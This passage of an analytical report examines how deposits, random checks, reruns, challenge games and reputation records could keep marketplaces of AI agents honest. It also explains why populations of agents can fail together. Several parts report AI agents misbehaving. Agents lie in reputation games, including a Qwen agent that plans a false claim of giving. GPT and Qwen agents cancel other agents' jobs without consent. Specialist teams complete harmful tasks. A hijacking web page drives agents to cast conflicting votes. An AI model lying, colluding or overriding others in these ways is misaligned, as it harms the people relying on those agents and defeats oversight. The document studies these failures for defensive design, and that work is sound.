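The formula assumes that checks catch every bad report they cover. If reviewers recognise only half of the bad reports they see, checking 5% of jobs is only as strong a deterrent as perfect checks on 2.5%, and the required deposit rises from $300 to $620. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, uses a different detection probability for each type of check and attack, and adjusts it for collusion among the checking agents. A marketplace could estimate its reviewers' error rate by slipping deliberately bad reports into their queue.

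The gain from cheating must also be known and limited. Suppose the supplier offers the seller $1,000 to leave a lawsuit out of an otherwise honest report. At a 5% checking rate, deterring this would take a deposit of $19,980, but the buyer doesn't know about the offer.

Each outstanding job also needs its own deposit, because a shared deposit can be too small to deter cheating at high volume. If one $300 deposit backs 100 simultaneous jobs, a seller can save $1,600 by cheating on all of them, while expecting to lose only about $400 in deposit and refunds.

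Many systems take only part of the deposit after each offence. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, show that a deposit can then be large enough to deter cheating on one job but too small to deter it over a long series of jobs. Suppose a seller with a $1,600 deposit saves $16 each time it cheats, always keeps its payment, and loses 20% of its remaining deposit each time a check catches it. If 5% of jobs are checked, the expected penalty for the first offence is 0.05 × 0.2 × $1,600 = $16, which equals the saving. After the seller is caught once and loses $320, the expected penalty for the next offence falls to $12.80, which is less than the $16 it saves by cheating.

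Shang and colleagues estimate from published parameters that a provider could earn 1.5% to 8% more by cheating than by working honestly on three existing protocols, all of which pass the one-job test. Taking the whole deposit at the first offence would solve this, but an honest provider would then lose its whole deposit after a single wrongful finding. Shang and colleagues instead propose checking suspicious providers more often, taking more from those with bad records, and keeping deposits locked for a time after a provider leaves.

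In a simulation of this with a typical base penalty of 20% of the deposit, the best strategy of cheating at a fixed rate still came out 2.9% ahead. At 30%, its advantage disappeared. The proof covers only providers that cheat at a fixed rate, and it assumes that cheating leaves some statistical trace. A market could also make offenders restore the full deposit before their next job.

Even a correctly sized deposit deters only people who care about losing the money. A rival who wants the buyer's acquisition to fail may be willing to lose $300. Someone who hijacks an honest seller's agent risks the operator's deposit rather than their own money.

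### Running the job again

When the job is to run a known program, the obvious check is to run it again and compare the results. Rounding complicates this, as it does with zero-knowledge proofs. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If the machine adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors split long sums in different ways, so two machines may get different results even when both run the program faithfully.

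*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) rewrites common operations so that different processors add numbers in the same order. This roughly doubled the time an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took to answer. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company that built the system, describes fixing the processor type and every driver version so that anyone with the same setup can reproduce an output exactly.

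Yao and colleagues instead accept small differences between results. They measured how far honest results differ across four types of graphics processor and treat anything outside that range as suspect. In tests on three models, no honest run triggered a dispute, and every attempt to change a model's answer while staying within the range failed. Looser limits based on rounding theory let through up to 2.4% of attacks on an 8-billion-parameter model. Recording the necessary data slowed ordinary runs by 0.3%.

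If two results do differ, nobody has to repeat the whole job to find out which is wrong. In Verde, a client gives the same work to two providers, and a referee with modest hardware settles any disagreement:

1. The providers send the referee hashes of their intermediate results at regular checkpoints.
2. The referee finds the first checkpoint where the hashes differ. The providers rerun the stretch just before it with closer checkpoints, and repeat this until only one step is in dispute.
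3. They compare hashes of the operations within that step and find the first one that differs.
4. The referee checks that both providers used the right operation and inputs. If so, it performs the operation itself and sees whose result is wrong.

The search must find a point where the two runs diverge, because they start alike and end differently. If each round divides the disputed work into eight parts, 11 rounds are enough to search 4 billion steps.

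Verde guarantees the correct result if at least one provider is honest. If every provider returns the same wrong answer, there is no dispute and the client accepts it. The client also has to pay for the work at least twice.

A rerun, like a proof of inference, cannot show that the supplier report is sound. If the model invented a lawsuit, an exact rerun will reproduce it. Reviewers can judge the report, but they may honestly disagree about its quality, and their disagreement can't be traced to one faulty step.

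### Who checks, and who decides

Paying two providers for every job is wasteful if most are honest. In EigenAI and TAO, one provider does the work, and its result stands unless somebody challenges it within a set period. EigenAI lets anyone ask a few randomly chosen nodes to rerun a job, but this light audit carries no penalty. A full challenge goes to a committee whose members rerun the job inside secure hardware, and the provider loses money unless two thirds of them confirm its output.

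Alves and colleagues point out that a single honest verifier can detect fraud. But the committee decides the verdict, and if just over a third of its members vote falsely, an honest provider is punished. The design therefore assumes that verifiers holding at least two thirds of the deposited money are honest. It also assumes that the secure hardware is intact.

Somebody must also have a reason to check for cheating. If deposits deter every cheat, challengers earn nothing and stop checking, so cheating becomes safe again. Yao and colleagues therefore add random audits, which users pay for through their fees.

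Rewarding challengers also lets a cheat recover part of its deposit by challenging itself from a fake account. Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025) analyse this attack in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*. If the reward is 90% of a $300 deposit, the cheat loses only $30. A protocol could destroy half of every forfeited deposit, but it would then need a $600 deposit to ensure that the cheat loses at least $300.

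Lee and colleagues prove that paying only one challenger can cause honest challengers to lose money, because a cheat that can pay to have its own challenge processed first takes the whole reward. If all successful challengers share the reward equally, a cheat that controls fewer than half of them gets less than half of it. The reward must still cover everyone's costs, so 20 challengers who each spend $16 need a reward of at least $320. Keeping the cheat below half also requires some limit on fake accounts.

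*A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025) states the assumption behind all these schemes that someone can find and demonstrate an error at finite cost. Discovering and proving that a supplier report omits a lawsuit may cost far more than any reward. Where quality is a matter of judgement, a panel has to vote, and its members need a reason to vote honestly.

*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) describes a system in which auditors of add-on skills for agents can lose both a deposit and their reputation. In a simulation of 600 rounds, honest auditors could absorb realistic errors, while those who repeatedly voted dishonestly lost money and reputation. The paper's analysis of a single round assumes that the other 19 of 20 auditors vote truthfully, so it offers little evidence about a bribed majority.

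In the Ethereum forum's *ERC-8004* discussion, developers describe two prototypes that turn verdicts into a public record. AgentChain narrows a disputed computation to one step and posts a score of 100 or 0 to the ERC-8004 registries. AgentBond lets two of three reviewers settle a dispute, and computes a score from completed jobs, forfeited deposits and dispute results. The contracts their developers cite are on test networks.

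An operator could fake this score by hiring its own agent through fake buyers and completing 30 genuine transactions for little more than the fees, although AgentBond's developer argues that nobody can fake it because every item in it is a blockchain transaction. Random checks by an outsider would make faking it more expensive, because the agent would have to do the fake jobs properly, at $16 each, or risk its deposit.

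### The Combined Evidence Protocol

The protocol that Kroehl proposes for checking whether a marketplace follows its own admission rules is the Combined Evidence Protocol. It produces a yes-or-no result from published data about "relying parties", the operators that depend on those rules. The result is "yes" only if all five of these conditions hold:

| Condition | Target for live use | Purpose |
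|---|---|---|
| Time since the thresholds were fixed, with no valid objection | 31 days | Gives others time to object |
| Relying parties that pass a test for fake identities | At least 101 | Shows wide adoption |
| Independent groups among these parties | At least 4 | Stops one circle of allies from supplying the numbers |
| Voting weight of any one party | At most 10% | Prevents individual dominance |
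| Voting weight of any one group | At most 33% | Prevents dominance by a group |

To repeat the calculation, an outsider reads a hash from a blockchain, downloads the data and checks that it matches the hash. The outsider then discards parties that are inactive, have low trust scores or look fake, sorts the rest into groups and tests the conditions. Two parties belong to the same group if they have mostly the same endorsers. The protocol measures this by dividing the number of endorsers they have in common by the number who endorse either one, with a threshold of 0.8.

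Kroehl claims that this leaves "no privileged measuring party". That is true of the arithmetic, but the trust scores and the test for fake identities come from a registry run by MolTrust, Kroehl's own company. The hash shows that nobody has changed the data since publication, but the data may have been false or incomplete from the start. In the first phase, only verifiers who have signed data-protection agreements can repeat the calculation. Kroehl plans to lift this restriction later by using zero-knowledge proofs.

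The grouping rule looks easy to evade. Two fakes with nine endorsers each, seven of them shared, have an overlap of 7/11, or about 0.64, so they can count as independent. An attacker with enough accounts could arrange this. In the published pseudocode, one objection from a party that passes the test for fakes also turns the result to "no", so a single undetected fake could force that result. Kroehl acknowledges that the registry has only dozens of agents and that nobody has tested its defences under attack.

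A more basic problem is that the five conditions measure how many separate parties rely on the rules and how evenly influence is spread among them, but don't cover any decision to admit or exclude an agent. To check whether a marketplace followed its rules, an outsider would have to recompute the verdicts on individual requests. MolTrust's software signs these verdicts separately.

The protocol therefore supports a claim about a score, but not about an agent's behaviour or a population's safety. The calculation currently runs with test settings of 11 parties and three groups, and some parts needed for live use do not exist yet.

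### Records sorted by task and quality of check

A score computed correctly from the record can still mislead a buyer if it mixes different types of work. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a separate record card for each type. Each entry lists what the agent did, how someone checked it, the outcome and the strength of the check. Automated tests count for more than a scan of the code, and a hostile review by an expert counts for more than either.

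Chishti and colleagues give the example of a security audit of a financial contract that handles $10 million. One agent has done 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate, but only ten security jobs, which automated scanners checked. A newer agent has done 50 debugging jobs and 30 security audits, and expert reviewers judged 85% of the audits successful. A single overall score would rank the first agent higher. Their system would choose the newer agent, or require a larger deposit from the first.

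That seems the better choice, although 30 audits is a small sample. If the next audit resembles those 30, an observed rate of 85% is compatible with a true rate from about 68% to 94%. Even at 85%, about one audit in seven fails, which is a serious risk with $10 million at stake.

Separate cards also make it harder for newcomers to get started, because an agent must build a new record for each type of work. They suit evidence of skill better than evidence of honesty. If an operator fakes test results in a debugging job, buyers have good reason to distrust its security audits too, so proven misconduct should probably appear on all of its agents' cards.

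*AgentReputation* is a concept that its designers have not built or tested. They leave open how to measure the strength of a check, how to handle reviewers who disagree, and how to stop agents and reviewers from colluding. If the entries are public, an outsider could check that a card follows from them. The card would also give buyers better evidence about an agent's future work than a single score, but they would still have to estimate how good that work will be. The card would not show whether the whole population is safe.

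### Authority that grows with reputation

Tomašev and colleagues propose using reputation to decide how much an agent may do. A little-known agent would face spending caps and mandatory oversight, while one with a strong record would work with little intervention. If an agent's score suddenly dropped, the system would immediately cancel its permissions, including any it had passed on to other agents. In fields such as healthcare or critical infrastructure, even a trusted agent would get access only for the task at hand, sometimes only with a human's approval.

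A cap, such as the spending limit on Maria's purchasing agent, holds whatever the agent's intentions, provided that the buyer's account enforces it. A good record cannot guarantee that an agent will stay within a limit. An outsider can check the cap and the software behind it. The guarantee does not cover how well the agent works within the limit or the harm that a bad report might do.

A higher cap requires a larger deposit to deter cheating. If the seller moves from $20 jobs to $2,000 jobs with the same proportions of cost and profit, the deposit needed at a 5% checking rate rises from $300 to $30,000. Tomašev and colleagues expect buyers to spend less on monitoring agents they trust. If the checking rate also fell to 1%, the deposit would have to be $158,000. A market that raises caps should therefore raise deposits too, or keep checking trusted agents just as often.

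Competitors could also abuse automatic cancellation by filing false complaints, which Tomašev and colleagues list among the threats to a reputation system. If complaints alone can lower a score enough to trigger cancellation, a competitor could shut down an honest agent and everyone working for it in the middle of a job. Requiring a confirmed finding before cancelling permissions would be safer, except where a delay could cause serious harm.

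To reach such findings, the proposal has the seller put down a deposit. The work counts as successful unless the buyer challenges it in time by putting down the same amount. If software cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides. To challenge the $20 report, the buyer would have to risk $300. If a successful challenge recovers only the $20, a buyer who knows the report is worthless would gain on average from challenging only if the panel's chance of error is below 6.25%. Requiring a smaller deposit from buyers, or giving those who win a share of the seller's deposit, would make challenges more worthwhile but might encourage false ones.

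Tomašev and colleagues did not build or test this system. Even if it worked as intended, limits on individual agents might not limit the harm they cause together.

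## Why safe individual agents may not make a safe population

A rating, a proof of inference and a deposit each concern one agent or one job. That may be enough for a buyer hiring one seller. A bank or a regulator that depends on thousands of agents also needs to know how they behave together.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues give four reasons why securing each agent does not ensure that the population is secure. Some agents know things that others don't, networks amplify small disturbances, groups can pursue aims that no member has, and attackers can reach many agents at once through shared memory. Covert coordination between agents adds to the problem.

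Harm can build up without any attacker. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. At first it could answer about 96% of factual questions about an article from the text, but by the eighth rewrite fewer than 60%. Each rewrite kept roughly 94% of what was left, so a check on any single step would have found little wrong. Current models are much better, but work in an agent population can pass through many more than eight agents.

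### Harmless parts, harmful whole

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues support the claim that certifying each component is not enough by citing a formal result from Spera (2026), *Safety is Non-Compositional*. Spera describes a system by its capabilities and by rules of the form "these capabilities together produce that one". The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything the system can reach from A by applying the rules until nothing new appears. The set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

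Suppose that one agent can read customer records (u₁), another can send files to outsiders (u₂), and leaking the records (f) takes both. Then

cl({u₁}) = {u₁} and cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, but cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

Spera's whole proof is one example, in which two agents are each safe but unsafe as a pair. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new, but the example rules out any general argument that a group is safe because each of its agents is safe.

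Spera also shows how to check whether a group is safe. The checker first lists the smallest dangerous combinations of capabilities, and a group is unsafe exactly when its members' joint capabilities include one of them. Checking a group against the list is quick, but compiling the list can be extremely hard. In an open population, the checker would also need to know what every agent can do, and protocols such as A2A keep most of that hidden.

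The pooled capabilities of a large population of agents will almost certainly include some dangerous combination. But the theorem assumes that agents share all their capabilities. Limits on what agents may pass to one another could separate capabilities that are dangerous in combination. For example, an agent with access to records could be given no channel to the agent that sends files.

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) measured how dividing work among agents affects safety. It gave single agents and teams three existing sets of harmful requests, for a web browser, a programming environment and a desktop computer. It compared 13 arrangements, which varied the agents' roles, the links between them and what each could remember. The table shows the share of harmful tasks that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed in six of these arrangements.

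| Arrangement | Browser (100 tasks) | Code (160 tasks) | Desktop (44 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Planner and one executor | 5.0% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Planner and two specialists | 38.0% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Planner and four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Four specialists without a planner | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

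Hagag and colleagues suggest that specialists who receive isolated steps, such as clicking or entering a line of text, cannot see the harm in the whole task. Agents without a planner see the full request and can refuse it, which may explain their good result in the browser. But no arrangement was safest in every setting, and the desktop figures rest on few cases (4.5% is two tasks and 15.9% is seven). Performance on harmless tasks did not reveal the risk either. In the browser, the team with two specialists completed 95.2% of them, slightly more than the single agent's 92.9%.

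Better safety training helped a great deal. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any arrangement and none of the coding tasks. However, even strong models became more vulnerable on desktop tasks when a planner delegated to an executor. Weaker models did much worse. Qwen3-VL completed 9% of harmful tasks alone and 40% with two specialists.

Each of these teams ran on a single model, and the planner often stopped the attack. In the browser team with two specialists, the planner refused 40% of the harmful requests, while the specialists refused only another 2%. In an open population, the planner may belong to the person making the request, in which case it would refuse nothing.

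### Identical certificates, different disasters

Agents can also fail together because they have something in common. Suppose that each of 1,000 agents has a certificate, and that the certificate is correct: the agent has a 0.1% chance of a serious failure in any month. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of failing in a given month. If they fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail in the same month is about one in ten million. If they all run on the same model and always fail together, the chance of any failure that month is only 0.1%, but all 1,000 fail when it happens.

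| | Independent failures | A tenth of the risk shared | All of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's monthly risk | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Average failures per month | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure in a month | 63% | 59% | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail in the same month | About 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ | 0.01% | 0.1% |

In the middle column, only a tenth of each agent's risk comes from a common cause. From month to month, the population looks almost the same as one whose agents fail independently. But the chance that all the agents fail at once rises from practically zero to 0.01% a month, or about 1.2% over ten years.

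Past conduct can be a misleading guide to this risk. With fully shared risk, there is a 98% chance that two years will pass without a failure, so all 1,000 agents will probably have perfect records. With independent risk, about 24 agents will have failed by then. The population whose agents can all fail at once will therefore usually have the better ratings.

Shared inputs can have a similar effect. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to divide themselves between two services, and each received a random number. In two of the models tested, groups completed fewer jobs when all members received the same number than when they received different ones. The agents chose each service about equally often in both cases, so the difference would have been hard to detect from statistics on individual choices.

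*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports a related failure in a traffic experiment. Agents running on the same model responded similarly to a shared warning about other drivers, even though their past journeys differed. In one group that mixed people and agents, people's journeys averaged 44 minutes and the agents' averaged 80.

### Different models, same mistakes

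Using different models would not fully prevent shared failures, because their errors overlap considerably. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, two models that both erred chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another, with 349 models and usually more options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

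Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the answer keys, which would make good models appear to err together. Tempting wrong answers probably explain more of it, and they would mislead a market's agents in the same way. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer 98.4% of the time, but the others often outvoted it.

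Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim. If they do so separately at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the joint rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose a buyer has two models check the supplier report, and each accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept only 1%. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, using one type of detector that reads a model's internal activity. With those correlations, two models from the same family would both accept 4.2% of false claims, and two from different families 3.3%. Halving each model's error rate to 5% would help more than using different families, reducing the share that both accept to 2.0% even within one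 family.

Their measurements on 15 open models were similarly discouraging. With that detector, 9.8% of false claims got past both models in a same-family pair, and 8.9% got past both models in a mixed-family pair. With a second type of detector, mixed-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

Adding more checkers helps little when they tend to make the same errors. If every pair of checkers has error correlation ρ, averaging n of them is equivalent to averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.26, nine checkers are equivalent to about three independent ones, and 500 to fewer than four. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study in which nine leading models provided only about as much independent information as two votes. Honest ratings have the same weakness if buyers use similar models to judge their purchases, and limiting each person to one account doesn't fix it.

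### A guarantee that covers the whole group

Computer scientists have had one kind of population guarantee since around 1980. A Byzantine fault is any misbehaviour at all, including telling different members of a group different things. A group of n agents can agree on a single decision despite f such members if

n ≥ 3f + 1,

so 100 agents can tolerate 33 faulty ones.

If at most 33 of 100 agents are faulty, the group must be able to decide with 67 votes, because the faulty agents may stay silent. Any two sets of 67 agents share at least 67 + 67 − 100 = 34 members, so at least one shared member is honest. An honest agent does not vote for two conflicting decisions, so two conflicting decisions cannot both get 67 votes.

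This is a verifiable guarantee in the full sense. Anyone can check the proof that honest members never act on conflicting decisions, even if an adversary controls any 33 members and can make them do anything. The protocol assumes a fixed list of members and signatures that nobody can forge. For the group to reach a decision, messages must also arrive eventually.

It is harder to be sure that no more than 33 members will be faulty. Suppose that 60 of the 100 run on the same model and one malicious web page hijacks them all. The attacker splits the 40 honest agents into two groups of 20, then has the 60 send the first group votes for one decision and the second group votes for the opposite decision. Each group counts 80 votes for its decision, more than the 67 needed, and acts on it. If the 60 stay silent instead, the other 40 can't decide anything.

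The group could allow at most 33 agents to run on the same model, which would require at least four models. This protects against a flaw in any one model, but a flaw shared by two could still disable more than 33 agents. An operator with many fake identities could also exceed the limit, so the membership list needs the same protection against Sybil attacks as a rating system does.

Even when the limit holds, the protocol guarantees only that the agents will agree, not that their decision will be good. If all 100 agents have read the same false accounts, they will agree that the supplier is solvent even if the protocol works correctly. Hagag and colleagues also warn that classical guarantees may not apply directly to language-model agents, which exchange free text instead of messages with fixed meanings. For a simple vote, a designer can largely avoid this problem by having ordinary software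 run the protocol and using the model only to choose the vote.

### When checking the whole is nobody's job

Groups can also do worse when every member is honest and competent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine copies of the same model, one managing and eight writing code. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

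The agents could not meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 of them at $4,000 each. Adding $500 for each of the other patients brings the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient, which is too high to meet the second goal. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up, over about 30 runs of each arrangement.

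Teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, 36 points for Opus 4.7, and only about one point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Neither a model's safety when working alone nor its team results on a different task therefore predicted its safety in a team.

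Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program, so they were less likely to test the whole program or to fix harm they noticed elsewhere. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average across the models. Adjusting for whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm and tried to fix it reduced the difference to about four points. Another model judged these behaviours from the transcripts and had to support each judgement with a quotation, but it also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its judgements. On the news task, the explanation held consistently for only one model.

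Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the whole system and authorized to change any part of it. A company can appoint such an agent for its own team, but in an open population nobody has the authority to appoint one.

### One agent for each customer

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied a situation closer to an open market, in which each agent serves a different person and all the agents draw on a shared resource. The study ran 77 scenarios in four settings, using up to five models in each, and compared the results with those of a coordinator, a single agent that received everyone's requests.

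In one setting, 4 to 16 agents acting as researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, teams that could exchange messages achieved 30% of the best possible value, while a coordinator achieved 64%. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. Many agents in larger teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Opus 5 never did, so this behavior depends at least partly on the model.

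At a fully booked clinic, agents had to find urgent appointments and rebook the patients they displaced. When information about a patient arrived over several calls, GPT-5.6-sol teams succeeded in 56.9% of cases and the coordinator in 92.6%. But separate agents do not necessarily do worse. Better instructions removed the gap for both Claude models tested, and across all the clinic scenarios they raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

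In the fourth setting, personal assistants placed group orders and bookings, and one customer had a special request. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. The request almost always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered before reading it. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed Claude attempts with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns succeeded, compared with 46% without the rule.

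A coordinator has to see everyone's requests, which competing businesses may not allow. The checkout rule doesn't need that access and works even if the agents don't trust one another. But every customer depends on whoever runs the checkout to apply the rule.

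## Experiments with reputation among agents

Game theory can show when honesty is in a seller's interest, but not whether buyers read a seller's record or whether sellers respond to what they could lose. Economists studied both questions in experiments with human traders, and computer scientists have more recently run similar experiments with AI agents.

### Human traders

In a field experiment published in 2006, Paul Resnick and colleagues had an established eBay dealer in vintage postcards sell matched items under the dealer's own name, which had a long and very good record, and under new names. Nobody in the experiment was trying to cheat. Buyers paid about 8% more for goods from the established name. On a $20 report that premium would be $1.60, so a seller would need ten jobs' premiums to match the $16 it can gain by cheating once. One or two bad ratings on a new name made no measurable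 difference to the price, perhaps because buyers already distrusted newcomers.

In a 2004 laboratory study by Gary Bolton, Elena Katok and Axel Ockenfels, sellers could keep a buyer's money without shipping anything. Some participants traded with strangers they knew nothing about, some with strangers whose past conduct they could see, and some with the same partner repeatedly. Feedback about strangers led to considerably more honest trade than no information, but less than repeated dealings did. One reason is that a buyer who takes a chance on a seller bears all the risk, while everyone else shares the resulting information.

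The experimenters supplied that feedback, so it was always true. Customers' own ratings are less reliable. Hu and colleagues note that nearly all Airbnb listings have between 4.5 and 5 stars, and that online ratings have risen largely because raters have become more lenient.

### Agents that remember their partners

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, tested a reputation system called RepuNet on 20 agents, all running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Some agents at first favoured the group and others favoured themselves. After each meeting, an agent wrote an opinion of its partner, scored it from −1 to 1 and decided whether to deal with it again. The agent also wrote an assessment of its own standing and could gossip about the partner to others.

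The agents faced three situations. In the first, a prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators got 3 points each and two defectors got 1 each. If only one agent defected, it got 5 and the other got nothing. In the second, agents chose whether to join an energy-saving programme that inconvenienced each of them but helped the group. In the third, an investor gave money to a trustee, the money doubled, and the trustee either shared it as agreed or broke the agreement. The table shows how often agents cooperated in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

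| What the agents had | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputations and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Reputations made a very large difference, but gossip added only two to four percentage points. The agents therefore relied mainly on their own opinions of partners they had already met. That works in a group of 20, but the buyer of the supplier report has never met the seller. The experiment is better evidence that it helps to remember partners and avoid bad ones than that it helps to consult a record written by strangers.

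The comparison may also exaggerate the effect. RepuNet regularly prompted agents to consider how others saw them, which could encourage good behaviour even if nobody used the scores. A fairer comparison would prompt all agents this way but show the scores to only some.

In the energy scenario, about 90% of the gossip was positive. Judging by human ratings, this could become a problem in a market, because buyers learn little when almost everyone is praised. Selfish agents could exploit their partners, but the main experiments had no agents planted to spread lies and did not let agents return under new names.

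### Gossip among strangers

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), nine agents met in pairs, one pair per round for 36 rounds. No pair met twice, so agents could not rely on past dealings with a partner. In each round, one agent could give up 1 point so that the other received 5. The recipient then posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. The prompts told every agent to care only about its own total payoff, so giving made sense only if it led other agents to give to the donor later.

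In theory, this kind of cooperation is possible if the discount factor is at least the cost of giving divided by its benefit, which is 1/5 here. Zhu and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 and told agents that the game would continue indefinitely. They ran the experiment five times with each of eight models from 2024 and 2025. The last column of the table comes from a further version in which donors could also post their own accounts, true or false.

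| Model | Giving without messages | Giving when recipients post | Giving when donors post too |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 92% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% | 73% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 15% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 71% |

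Messages from recipients greatly increased giving in every model. To test whether incentives explained this, Zhu and colleagues reduced the discount factor to 0.1, at which giving is no longer in a player's interest. DeepSeek's reasoning mode then never gave and o4-mini gave 1% of the time, as the theory predicts. GPT-4o mini still gave every time. It also gave 96% of the time when the prompt said the game would end after 36 rounds, although a purely selfish player would have no reason to give in that case.

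GPT-4o mini's generosity in this game is therefore weak evidence that reputation works. RepuNet's main results also come from this model, but there it seldom cooperated without the reputation system, so a general habit of cooperating cannot explain why it cooperated more with the system in place. Its behaviour seems to depend heavily on how the prompt describes the situation.

This was also a short and easy test of the theory, because each agent made only four decisions about giving and the discount factor was far above the level at which cooperation becomes possible.

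### A small market with reviews

Zhu and colleagues also set up a market with six sellers and six buyers that more closely resembles the supplier report. A good product cost the seller 1 point to make and a bad one cost nothing. Buyers could order a customised product for 3 points, order a standard one for 1, or refuse to buy. Delivering a bad customised product instead of a good one raised the seller's profit from 2 points to 3. Buyers then posted reviews for later buyers to read.

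With DeepSeek's reasoning mode, reviews raised the share of good products from 11% to 99% and the share of orders for customised products from 8% to 95%. Kimi-K2 sellers improved almost as much, from 26% to 99%, but buyers were slow to reward them, with only 38% of purchases customised. The share of good products rose only from 82% to 83% with o4-mini, and from zero to 13% with GPT-4o mini.

Sellers had less incentive to cheat here than in the supplier report case, where cheating multiplies the seller's profit on a job by five. Unlike buyers of supplier reports, buyers here also knew exactly how good their purchase was, because the software told them before they wrote a review.

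When Zhu and colleagues replaced the written messages in the giving game with an unexplained 0 or 1, o4-mini gave only 20% of the time. When the prompt explained that 1 meant approval and 0 was a warning, it gave 99% of the time. Four of the other models did worse with explained numbers than with written messages. A public rating system therefore needs a scale that raters and readers both understand, and some agents may also need the reasons behind a rating.

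### When agents can lie

Some agents posted false messages without being told to. In one case, a Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had given nothing. In another, a Qwen agent accused a generous donor of defecting and advised others not to help it. Cooperation continued despite some false messages.

Zhu and colleagues then tested deliberate attacks. They added an agent that never gave or posted, and the others gave to it less as reports of its behaviour accumulated. In a separate test, two colluding agents refused to give, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more on average than the colluders, because they could compare the accusations with their own experience.

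Two liars are a milder threat than a Sybil attack. Most agents in an open market would also have no experience of their own to check the liars' claims against.

Letting donors describe their own behaviour did more damage. LLaMA's rate of giving fell from 94% to 15%, Kimi's from 73% to 22% and Qwen's from 69% to zero. Zhu and colleagues conclude that cooperation generally survives dishonest self-reports. That is fair for the other five models, but cooperation collapsed in these three even though recipients could still contradict a lie.

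In one transcript, a Qwen agent reasoned that nobody had a record yet in the first round, so it could keep its point and claim to have given it away. It expected the recipient to expose the lie but thought later agents might not know whom to believe. The strategy was short-sighted, since these groups ended up with much lower payoffs, but it would make more sense for an operator that planned to make one large sale and disappear.

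### Building reputation into the reward

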